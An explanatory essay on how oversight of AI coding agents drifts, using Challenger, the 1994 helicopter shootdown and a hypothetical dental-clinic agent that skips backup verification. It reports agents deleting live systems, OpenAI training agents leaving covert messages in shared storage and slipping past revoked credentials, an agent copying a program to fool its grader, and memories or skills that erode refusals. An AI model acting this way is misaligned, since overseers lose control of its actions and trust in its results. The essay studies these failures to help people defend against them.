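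A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of an agent's commands if nearly all of them are harmless. Users do reject Claude Code's plans for whole tasks 39% of the time. But a user can reject a plan merely because it isn't what they wanted, so the approval rate for commands and the rejection rate for plans don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

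An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

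The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session is what one would expect if people learn from uneventful prompts to stop reading, although tiredness could also cause it. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace these prompts with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the result is bad news for the dental team's approval step, because the testers missed clearly dangerous commands, and a request to use the most recent verified backup would look far more harmless.

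Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

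These figures describe a check that people have weakened. They don't show that users knowingly accept workarounds, since most of the commands were presumably routine. The danger is that a standing permission covers workarounds as well as routine commands. Once a user has allowed every Python program, a program that deletes the appointments runs without the user seeing it, just as one that repairs a date format does.

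### Whether experienced users have stopped watching

The same habits may be a sign of growing skill. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in around 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

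Anthropic concludes that newcomers approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach can be better than clicking through prompts, and given how few dangerous commands the testers caught, giving up the prompts may reduce safety little. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

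Anthropic names two other possible causes. Claude Code required approval by default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit themselves once they knew how. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic doesn't mention that people who found the agent unreliable may have given up before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group in the comparison.

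The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. Anthropic had its model sort a large sample by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller groups of users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed what they wanted. Users were mostly watching whether the work was going well. No category on the published list covers agents breaking rules, although a few such cases may fall under "corrections" or "excessive".

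That kind of attention will catch an agent that is failing, but will often miss one that succeeds by breaking the rules. When the dental team's agent reuses the old verification file, the new field appears, the clinics are happy and an experienced supervisor has no reason to interrupt. After 300 such changes, the team can reasonably trust the agent to change the database correctly. But it has learned almost nothing about whether the agent verifies backups, because it would have seen the same 300 successes either way.

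The team can have good reason for trust on this point too, but only if it has direct evidence. If someone restored a sample of the backups each month and every one opened, the team would have some justification for relaxing its approval step. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The argument applied to AI companies

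Rehberger's December 2025 warning about "it worked last time" reasoning concerns organisations that deploy AI. Willison connected it to prompt injection, and wondered whether anyone would care about the weakness before it caused a loss large enough to make headlines. Past success is an especially poor guide to the risk of prompt injection because an attacker can wait until many organisations have dropped their checks, whereas the weather on launch day didn't depend on how much NASA trusted its seals. A team can learn very little from months of harmless web pages about the first page written to hijack its agent.

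Barkett and colleagues examine the companies that develop the most advanced models. They draw on the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that four mechanisms from those disasters now operate together in AI development.

- Production pressure comes from competition between a handful of companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China. As at NASA before Challenger, those who argue for caution have to overcome those who argue for speed.
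- False assurance from prior success arises when companies treat good benchmark results and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.
- Structural secrecy follows from the way companies separate safety teams, product teams and leadership. Safety researchers may document a problem without having any authority over the release.
- Erosion of independent oversight is, in their view, perhaps the most advanced of the four. Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. The paper compares this to the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

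The comparison is strongest on oversight, because anyone can see who writes and enforces a company's safety policy. It is weakest on structural secrecy, because outsiders can rarely see how information moves inside a company and rely largely on accounts by researchers who left. Barkett and colleagues also chose their three cases from among disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases can show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they end in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every high-risk industry it examined, from rail to healthcare. If the mechanisms are that common, though, most organisations that display them probably don't suffer a disaster, so finding them in an AI company is weak evidence of how close it is to one.

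Normalisation of deviance requires a standard to deviate from. NASA had one, because its engineers had designed the joint so that gas would not reach the rings. AI development has few mature standards, and Barkett and colleagues note that industry practice then becomes the baseline. A critic may therefore call a practice deviant even though the company never held itself to anything stricter. The concept fits best where a company has published a commitment and later loosened it.

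Even then, a company that loosens a policy may have drifted, or it may have learned that the old version was badly drawn up. Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence fits both readings. To tell them apart, they propose comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies and checking what happened around each change. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If they are normalising deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the language should become more permissive. They have not yet done this analysis.

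The shuttle programme would have given a mixed result on such a test, because it both learned about a joint and normalised its risk in the same winter. In December 1982, Marshall reclassified the joint after new test results, which made the official assessment stricter. Less than four months later, a week before a launch, a waiver removed the practical effect of that change. Timing alone can also mislead. The shuttle flew nine times in 1985, so almost any decision that year came shortly before a launch. AI companies also release models often, and each release brings both new safety information and new competitive pressure.

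The test is more useful if you know why a change was made as well as when. Suppose the dental team stops requiring a person to approve new database fields. If it did so after checking the last 200 approvals and finding that no reviewer had caught a fault, it was at least responding to evidence, although the reviewers might not have been reading the changes. If it did so in the week when a large chain of clinics signed up and the queue of changes doubled, production pressure is the more likely explanation. If both happened in the same week, an outsider could ask what the team would have done had the 200 approvals turned up three serious faults.

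## How working practice separates from the written rules

NASA's managers loosened their standard for the booster seals in formal reviews, with an analysis to support each step. Practice can also move away from the rules without any shared decision, when several groups each adjust their own part of the work and don't hear about the others' changes. Snook developed the idea of practical drift to explain a case of this kind, the 1994 shootdown over northern Iraq.

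### The shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, a multinational force closed the airspace over northern Iraq to Iraqi aircraft to protect Kurdish refugees. US Air Force fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, and US Army Black Hawk helicopters flew regularly to the ground headquarters at Zakhu, a town just inside it. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar plane, tracked both. *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites Pentagon officials on further safeguards: pilots due to share hostile airspace were supposed to meet the day before, they had four ways to make radio contact in the air, and fighter pilots could identify an aircraft by sight.

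Leveson, Allen and Storey reconstruct the events of 14 April 1994 in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Two Black Hawks entered the zone, landed at Zakhu and set off for Irbil, a town deep inside it. Two F-15 fighters entered about an hour after the helicopters, and within two minutes the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow contact. He queried it electronically and got no valid reply. He flew past to look at it, mistook the Black Hawks for Russian-built helicopters of a type that Iraq used, and cleared his wingman to fire. Each fighter destroyed one helicopter.

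The weather was clear and the crews were experienced. According to an Air Force official familiar with the inquiries, investigators identified more than 130 mistakes but no single cause.

### The rules each group had left behind

A standing order required fighters to sweep the zone before any other coalition aircraft went in. The helicopters flew to Zakhu so often that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it.

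The helicopter crews also stayed on the radio frequency meant for the approach to the zone. The operation's commander testified that staff had described this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The standing order required F-15 pilots to turn off the anti-jamming mode when they spoke to several other types of aircraft without it, but did not list the Black Hawk, so changing frequency would not have put the two crews in contact. The helicopters' transponders, which answer electronic queries with a code, were also sending the code for flights outside the zone. Their pilots didn't know that a different code applied inside.

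Aboard the radar plane, one controller handled aircraft flying to the zone and a second handled those inside it. The first controller passed each fighter to the second at the border, but the controllers had stopped doing this for helicopters, probably because most helicopter flights were short and stayed near the border, so they would have needed two handovers in quick succession. On 14 April, the second controller therefore didn't know the helicopters were in the zone. The first controller didn't recognise the call sign the pilots gave for their destination, and assumed they would stay near the border as usual.

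Snook attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues disagree, noting that controllers normally kept helicopters with the first controller even when the two sat side by side. Under their explanation, the case is a better example of drift, because a habit caused the missed handover and the broken terminal only made the problem worse.

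The fighter pilots worked from a simplified version of the rules, because officers had shortened the conditions for opening fire when passing them on in briefings. The full rules required pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to a senior officer on the radar plane and wait for his approval, but some pilots believed they could decide for themselves if a threat was imminent. The lead pilot neither reported nor waited. He asked his wingman to confirm the identification, and the wingman replied "tally two", meaning that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as agreement. He was also in a hurry because F-16s from another squadron would soon arrive and might get the credit. Snook adds that peacetime pilots rarely had a chance at combat.

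Only some of these departures fit Snook's definition of drift. Commanders had formally approved the exception to the sweep, and the helicopters sent the wrong code because their crews didn't know it was wrong. Nobody had written a procedure for handling helicopters inside the zone, so the controllers had adapted the one for fighters. The fighters also made a second kind of electronic query, which should have worked whatever code the helicopters sent. It returned the right answer for about a second and then failed, and investigators never found out why. A reliable reply might have saved the helicopters despite all the departures.

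### Why each group trusted the others

The F-15 pilots had heard repeatedly that no friendly helicopters were in the zone, and the rule about the sweep gave them no reason to doubt it. The senior officer on the radar plane expected the pilots to consult him before firing, as the rules required. The pilots and the officer each relied on a part of the plan that somebody else had stopped following.

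The commander above both services had tried to see things for himself. He often rode as a passenger on the helicopters, and it seemed to him that the radar plane was tracking them well. He also flew F-16s, and when he saw the helicopters' schedules in the daily orders at that squadron's briefings, he concluded that every squadron received them. The head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to obtain the schedules, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15 squadron flew higher and had never asked for them. Because the F-16 squadron had solved the problem for itself, the commander, who could have solved it for every squadron, did not see it.

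There were warnings before the shootdown. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They got new radios only after the shootdown. A week before it, the fighter group had held a safety meeting about a run of close calls. These warnings could have prompted someone to compare the two services' practices, but the 1991 reorganisation had abolished the post responsible for coordinating the services. The Army's helicopter unit had also sent nobody to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

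Leveson and colleagues call it asynchronous evolution when one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it don't. A team that runs agents can have this problem without loosening any rule. If the dental team replaces its agent's model with one that tries many more routes after an error, the limits it chose for the old model may no longer be enough.

### Snook's four states

Snook's model combines two properties of an organisation. One is coupling, which is how directly and quickly what happens in one part affects another. The other is whether people act by rule, following the procedure, or by task, doing whatever the job seems to need. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) explains how an organisation moves through the four combinations.

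| State | Coupling | People act by | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | Rule | Yes |
| Engineered | Loose | Rule | No |
| Applied | Loose | Task | Yes |
| Failed | Tight | Task | No |

In the designed state, planners write rules for the worst case they can imagine, in which every group depends on every other. No planner wants to be blamed for a rule that was too lax, so they add requirements rather than leave them out.

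The rules then go into use, and the organisation enters the engineered state. Most days are nothing like the worst one, and the groups hardly affect each other. A controller who hands over a helicopter twice in a few minutes can see the time this takes but no benefit. The state is unstable because experienced staff notice every day that the rules don't fit their work.

Each group resolves the mismatch between the written rules and its own work by keeping the steps it needs and dropping the rest. This brings the organisation to the applied state, which can last for years because the adapted practice suits ordinary conditions and each uneventful day makes it seem more acceptable.

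An unusual event can make the groups depend on each other again, which puts the organisation in the failed state, where everyone acts by local habit while assuming the others are following the original plan. On 14 April, the helicopters flew deep into the zone, and the fighters' safety checks came to depend on what the controllers and helicopter crews had done. After such a failure, managers tend to write tighter rules, and the cycle begins again.

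Drift stays invisible in the applied state because loosely coupled groups don't interfere with each other. If the controllers skip a handover while no fighter is near the helicopters, nobody outside the radar plane notices. An inspector watching only the controllers would see an efficient crew. To detect the drift, someone has to compare what each group does with what the others assume it does, and on an ordinary day no one's job requires that.

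Snook built the model to explain one accident, and Bisbey observed in 2014 that everything known about practical drift came from studying accidents afterwards. We therefore can't use the model to work out how many organisations remain in the applied state indefinitely without harm, or how long they usually stay there. It is more useful for deciding which assumptions to check than for making predictions.

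### Workarounds in hospitals

Evidence from everyday work supports the step from the engineered to the applied state. Many hospitals use bar codes to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the computer warns of any mismatch with the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses got around these systems. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, joined one hospital's analysis of possible failures and examined the systems' logs of overridden warnings.

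The study identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Today's Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that it covered nearly 308,000 doses at five hospitals, and that nurses overrode warnings for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. If the rate for medications applied to all the doses, nurses overrode about 32,000 warnings. An override isn't always a mistake, because the warning itself may be wrong, so these figures are a better measure of how often the system got in nurses' way than of how often patients were in danger.

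Koppel and colleagues found that most workarounds came from poor process design. Some drugs had no bar code, others had several, and on some a label covered the code. A nurse might have to wake a patient to scan the wristband before giving a drug through a drip. Koppel and colleagues advised hospitals to make following the policy easier than departing from it. Patient Safety Solutions (2021) reports that a study 13 years later still found rampant problems with bar-code systems.

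The same newsletter describes a nurse who found a drug's label smudged, copied the label from the hospital's ordering system and carried on. The check tested only whether the computer received a valid code, and a code copied from the ordering system did not prove which drug the nurse was holding. The dental team's agent did the same thing when it pointed the database tool to the previous day's verification file.

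The hospital study links workarounds to obstacles, which fits Snook's account of why people leave the rules. It doesn't follow nurses over time, so it can't show practice gradually moving away from procedure. It also doesn't show that the nurses had stopped caring about the rules, since a nurse whose scanner won't read a label has to choose between following the rule and giving the patient medicine, a problem that a reminder of the policy would not fix.

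### Two people loosen two checks

The dental team has already begun to accept old verification files. Suppose that in March the team lead looks through past reviews and finds that reviewers have approved every new field and every merge of duplicate patient records. She sets the approval system to let these "routine" changes through automatically. She has good reason to think this is safe, because the agent still gets access to the live database for only one change at a time. She sees her change to the system as just a setting and doesn't edit the written procedure.

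In July, the system that grants one-time access starts failing on some nights, and clinics have to wait until morning for their changes. The engineer who manages accounts checks the procedure, which still requires a person to read and approve every change. He concludes that the agent can't do anything a colleague hasn't seen, so he gives it permanent access.

Each of them has relied on the check that the other removed. Neither was careless given what they knew, and a reviewer looking at either decision alone might well have agreed with it.

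The combined effect is larger than either of them would expect. In the original design, the agent got access to the live database only after approval, so it had to submit a change first. With permanent access, the agent can run a command on the live database without submitting anything, and the approval system will have no record of it. The engineer thought he was removing a nuisance and keeping the approval step, but the access restriction he removed was what enforced that step.

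This makes no difference for months, because the agent mostly adds fields and merges genuine duplicates. Then a large clinic sends a list of patients with many birth dates missing. The agent treats people with the same name as duplicates and merges their records. The approval system passes the merges as routine, the access is already open, and the backup may be one that nobody has tried to restore. The clinic's records now depend all at once on three checks that seemed largely unrelated on an ordinary day, which is Snook's failed state.

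### How permissions and instructions drift

In the dental team's case, the slow part of the drift happens among people. An agent can switch from following the rules to just getting the task done within a single run, sometimes after one failed command. The settings that determine what it can then access build up over months, as people make small decisions and may not know about each other's.

A standing access grant is often an exception that nobody withdrew. Like the helicopters' exception, it is harmless while everyone who depends on it knows about it. It becomes a problem when a colleague designs another check assuming the agent has no such access.

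People add commands to a pre-approved list one at a time, but the agent can combine them. One engineer lets the dental team's agent read patient records without asking, so that it can answer questions about duplicates. Another lets it upload files to the support desk, so that it can attach error logs. Together, the two entries let it send patient records to the support desk, which neither engineer approved. Entries can also be very broad, as they were for nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users.

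The loss of a check may matter only when something else is wrong. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code handle changes to a website from start to finish. A setup mistake on his new laptop left the tool unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It deleted the live system, including a database with years of course data, which he later recovered with help from his hosting company. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. If the laptop had been set up correctly, the same way of working might have gone well for a long time.

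Instruction files, the text files an agent reads at the start of a run for standing guidance on how to work, can drift from the official procedure. After a bad evening, someone on the dental team might add the line "if verification times out, use the latest file". The official procedure is unchanged, but the agent now has a written instruction to depart from it, and will probably do so even when a second attempt at verification would have succeeded.

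Practice can also separate from the written rules when it improves and nobody updates the document. In March 2026, Amazon said that an engineer in its retail business had contributed to an outage by following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Experienced staff often know which pages to ignore. An agent that reads the whole wiki may not, and may pass on old guidance without indicating its age.

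Shared credentials hide the drift from anyone who checks the logs. If an agent logs in with an engineer's account, the logs show the engineer's name beside everything it does. The agent also gets permissions chosen for that engineer. A company may let a senior engineer delete a live system because it trusts her not to do so without good reason. Her judgement then acts as a check that isn't written into any configuration file, and an agent using her account can delete the system without it.

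### The outage at Amazon Web Services

In December 2025, an agent with broad permissions caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the main account, a Financial Times report citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

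Amazon disputes this interpretation and says the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions attached to an account. It calls the misconfiguration a user error that could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the outage. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

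The reports also differ on a second outage. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another of the company's AI tools had been involved in it, and a senior AWS employee called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

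Gizmodo answered that although a person could have made the same error, an agent made it. This is a fair reply to Amazon's remark that the AI's involvement was a coincidence, although one incident can't show that agents make such errors more often. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the system. But excessive permissions do harm only when someone uses them, and an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to solve a problem, so the role and the agent both contributed.

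After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A company might well add this requirement after a purely human mistake, so the change is compatible with the claim of simple user error, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile. The change does show that at least some people could previously reach live systems without peer review.

Neither side has published the facts needed to tell whether this was drift. If AWS required a second approval and engineers gradually came to see it as normal for agents to work without one, practice had separated from procedure as Snook describes. If someone set up the role wrongly the week before, it was simply an error. If no rule covered changes made by agents, there was no procedure to drift from. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that somebody was relying on a limit that no longer existed, or never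 had. Sherwood News reports that, according to employees, Amazon closely tracked a target for 80% of its developers to code with AI every week. That is evidence of pressure to use the tools, but not that anyone loosened a permission because of it.

The outage does not clearly count as a workaround either. Kiro had permission to make changes and made a very bad one, but none of the reports describes it breaking a rule or getting past a refusal.

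The role's history could settle whether practice had drifted. It would show who widened the permissions, when and why, and how many changes had gone through without a second approval before the one that failed. The dental team could check for drift in its own settings, which would show that one person made a change in March and another made one in July, while the written procedure still describes the checks as they were in February.

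## How workarounds persist and spread from agent to agent

The dental team's checks weakened because people changed settings and left them changed. An agent's workaround also needs something to preserve it. For example, an agent might get past a timeout on Monday by pointing the database tool to an old verification file. On Tuesday it starts again from the same model and instructions, having learned nothing from Monday. It may take the same shortcut, but only because it has met the same obstacle.

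A repeated workaround therefore doesn't prove that anything has spread. In the earlier estimate, the dental team's agent met 15 timeouts a month and worked around three. Without a record of past runs, that rate should stay about the same. If the agent saves the workaround as its standard method, it could use it for all 15 timeouts. Four kinds of record can have this effect.

| Carrier | What it holds | Who reads it next | What removes it |
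|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Summaries of past runs and how they turned out | Usually the same agent, on similar tasks | Deleting the entry and any later entries based on it |
| Skills and instruction files | A procedure, sometimes with working code | Any agent that loads the file | Correcting or deleting every copy |
| Shared storage | Notes, files and passwords that agents leave behind | Any agent with access | Deleting the contents and closing the access |
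| Training | A changed tendency in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Every run of the model, and of models derived from it | Retraining or withdrawing the model |

### Memory kept between sessions

An agent with memory writes a short summary after a task, and a program stores it. When a new task arrives, the program finds the entries closest to it in meaning and adds them to the text the model reads. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can go wrong when agents save the runs that received good feedback. The dental team's agent would save a run in which verification timed out, the agent used the latest file, and the change went through. The feedback would not prompt it to add that nobody had tested the backup.

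Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how accumulated experience affects an agent's caution. The coding agent they tested ran on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and extracted strategies from its past attempts. After it worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change. The study measured refusals rather than compliance with procedures, but both depend on the agent stopping when it could carry on.

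Shao and colleagues also looked at shortcuts that had earned good feedback. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and ratings. In one, a medical agent whose past reassurance had been rated well told a patient with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Seven leading models gave an unsafe response in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memory. The researchers wrote the misleading memories themselves, so the figure measures the effect of such memories, not how often agents acquire them.

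They also simulated a customer-service agent that built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then abruptly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each measurement, but it shows that the change need not be gradual.

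Harmless memories can have a similar effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models gather experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven complied more often than before on all three tests. On one web-browsing test, compliance rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

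A longer prompt can itself make a model less careful, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o complied with 51% of the requests when it had the memories and 38% when it had the extra instructions. Retrieving more memories at a time made the problem worse, and no model regained its original caution as it accumulated experience.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the memories, which describe how to carry out and finish a task but rarely include a case where the right decision was to stop. The dental team's agent would have hundreds of entries about completed changes and perhaps none about a change it rightly held back. Adding examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

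An agent can also learn to drop a precaution because easy work didn't need it. In an experiment in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), agents answering mathematics questions lost 0.7 points if they used a coding tool and 0.2 if they reasoned unaided. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on a simple question and 5 on a hard one. Skipping the tool made sense on simple questions. On a hard one, using it was worth the larger deduction if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

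The researchers gave each agent up to five simple questions, with a record of its choices and scores, before testing it on hard ones. A small model, Qwen3-4B, used the tool 45.2% of the time with no history and 24.8% after five simple questions. A version with extra training in tool use fell further, from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on hard questions fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's use of the tool fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

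This resembles the behaviour of the students who learned the odds by pressing buttons and came to prefer the risky button. Of these experiments, it is also the closest to the dental team's situation, where a backup seems unnecessary on every ordinary day. But no rule required the agents to use the tool, so the experiment shows a habit weakening rather than a rule being broken. Most of the models were also much smaller than those that companies now use for serious work.

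Deleting the memory seems to undo most of the harm. When *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested models without the stored entries, unsafe responses fell substantially. Shao and colleagues tried a milder remedy, which helped less. They told their coding agent to treat its memories only as references and decide for itself, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Deleting everything also discards the useful things the agent has learned, so a team has some reason to delay it.

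### Skills and instruction files

A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file with steps and sometimes code, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. It gives instructions, whereas a memory entry describes something that happened once. The dental team's agent might turn its Monday shortcut into a skill for applying database changes, with "use the latest verification file" as step three. The skill could easily omit the timeout that prompted the shortcut, and then the agent would skip verification even on evenings when the tool works.

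*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of overgeneralisation in a simulated personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional person's email, finances, health and travel. The assistant first did ordinary tasks, with feedback that pushed it to be more complete or efficient, and could update its instruction files, memory or skills. The researchers then froze it and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely. One assistant had written itself a tool that hid sensitive details only when that option was switched on, though hiding them should have been the default.

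Assistants that had updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while unchanged copies failed none. The gap is this wide partly because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the updated assistant would fail and the unchanged one would pass. Across all the versions of the tests they tried, the updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). These rates are a better guide to the size of the effect, although the search influenced them too.

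The updated assistants also completed more tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%, so a company that judged them by finished work would have seen an improvement and kept the updates. Skills led to the most failures, at 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for instruction files and 37.1% for memory. Das and colleagues attribute this to the agent being able to rerun a mistake once it is part of a skill. In instruction files, failures often came from a new rule with a word such as "always" overriding an older safety rule.

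In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of skills by wiping everything between tasks except the skill library, so any change in later behaviour had to come through the saved files. Each series had 21 tasks, nine of them harmful, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a project so that it sends private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent sends out the settings again.

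All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, and 15 of them caused harm in the new session. The researchers planted the harmful requests, so this wasn't innocent drift, but it shows that an agent can repeat an unsafe method without being asked once the method is in the library. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0% when Mao and colleagues had a second model read each new skill and delete or narrow its unsafe steps, and ranked risky skills lower in the agent's library searches.

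Agents that learn only from successful runs seem particularly likely to save bad methods, because they can see that the steps worked but not which of them they should have left out. On a benchmark of web tasks, *SkillHarness* (2026) found that 43.6% of the skills acquired with one existing learning method were unsafe, and 75.0% of those acquired with another.

Fixing a faulty skill doesn't always fix how agents use it. Shao and colleagues had eight models write a tool for a harmless task, then reuse it in a similar task where security mattered. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool had a flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent left out a check that the new task needed. For instance, a tool that unpacks archives is safe for archives the user made, but dangerous for one built to overwrite system files.

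Skills also spread between organisations. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,000 skill files, warns that even a well-meant skill can contain passwords, unsafe commands or assumptions about a particular computer, and that an agent may follow all of it as instructions. If the dental team's engineer gives her skill to three other teams, correcting her own copy leaves theirs unchanged. Those teams may not have the broken tool that led to the shortcut, or know that it existed.

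### Shared storage that other agents read

Agents can pass information to each other through any place where one can write and another can read, even without a memory system or a skill library. In May 2026, OpenAI's training agents shared a login to a store of software packages. One agent lacked a file it needed, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents that were probing the store found notes like this and began to add their own. At this stage they didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the login they were given let them write files.

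Nobody had designed the store for messages, and some of the early notes weren't meant as messages. OpenAI found that agents in training had often written notes into shared systems to remind themselves of something or to test something. Other agents that found these notes sometimes concluded that other agents were using the system and that they could collaborate through it. OpenAI thinks the idea of collaborating this way came partly from legitimate training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

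A note in shared storage can reach agents working on unrelated tasks, and it can include details that a memory summary might leave out, such as a working password. Removing the notes isn't enough to stop the practice. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Three days later, agents found a way to leave messages in another copy of the store by writing them into folder names. The model behind these agents had undergone training while the first message board existed. That doesn't prove that the agents learned the habit in training, but it is what one would expect if the habit persisted in the model as well as in the store.

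Han and colleagues tested how a practice spreads when agents can see each other's results. In each of three rounds, eight copies of a small model chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise it fell by 20%. Those who stayed out kept what they had. After every round, all eight saw what the others had chosen and earned. In one series, where four colluders were enough, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, although the researchers had trained them not to.

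When the threshold was six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion dwindled, often to almost nothing. This is partly because an agent does better by joining once five agents are colluding and only four are needed. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents were imitating each other or sensibly judging the odds. The distinction may not matter much to an organisation, because a check that makes the first workaround fail also stops it from leaving a record of success for other agents to follow.

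### Training that rewards the result

Training stores a workaround in the model's weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well, and later attempts use the updated weights, so a trick that one agent finds can make every other copy slightly more likely to try something similar. Agents can pick up the trick without reading a note about it, and there is no file that someone could inspect and delete.

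OpenAI looked for this effect in the models behind its July incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test only from outside. It found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, used the flaw to reach the program, and copied the program into its answer. The grader rewarded the copy. OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that this general kind of out-of-bounds probing rose over the course of one of the training runs that contributed to the main model.

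The overall rate of unauthorised communication, however, stayed roughly constant during one such run, while the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. A monitor that counted only incidents would have missed the increase. It would also miss the change if the dental team's agent kept taking three shortcuts a month but moved from skipping a log entry to skipping the backup.

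These findings come from training runs that OpenAI examined because it already knew something had gone wrong. The models were also becoming more capable during training, which could have increased both the probing and its success. OpenAI's explanation, that rewards reinforced the behaviour, is still the most natural one, because OpenAI found cases in which the grader rewarded the behaviour. Measuring how much of the rise those rewards caused would require repeating the training without them.

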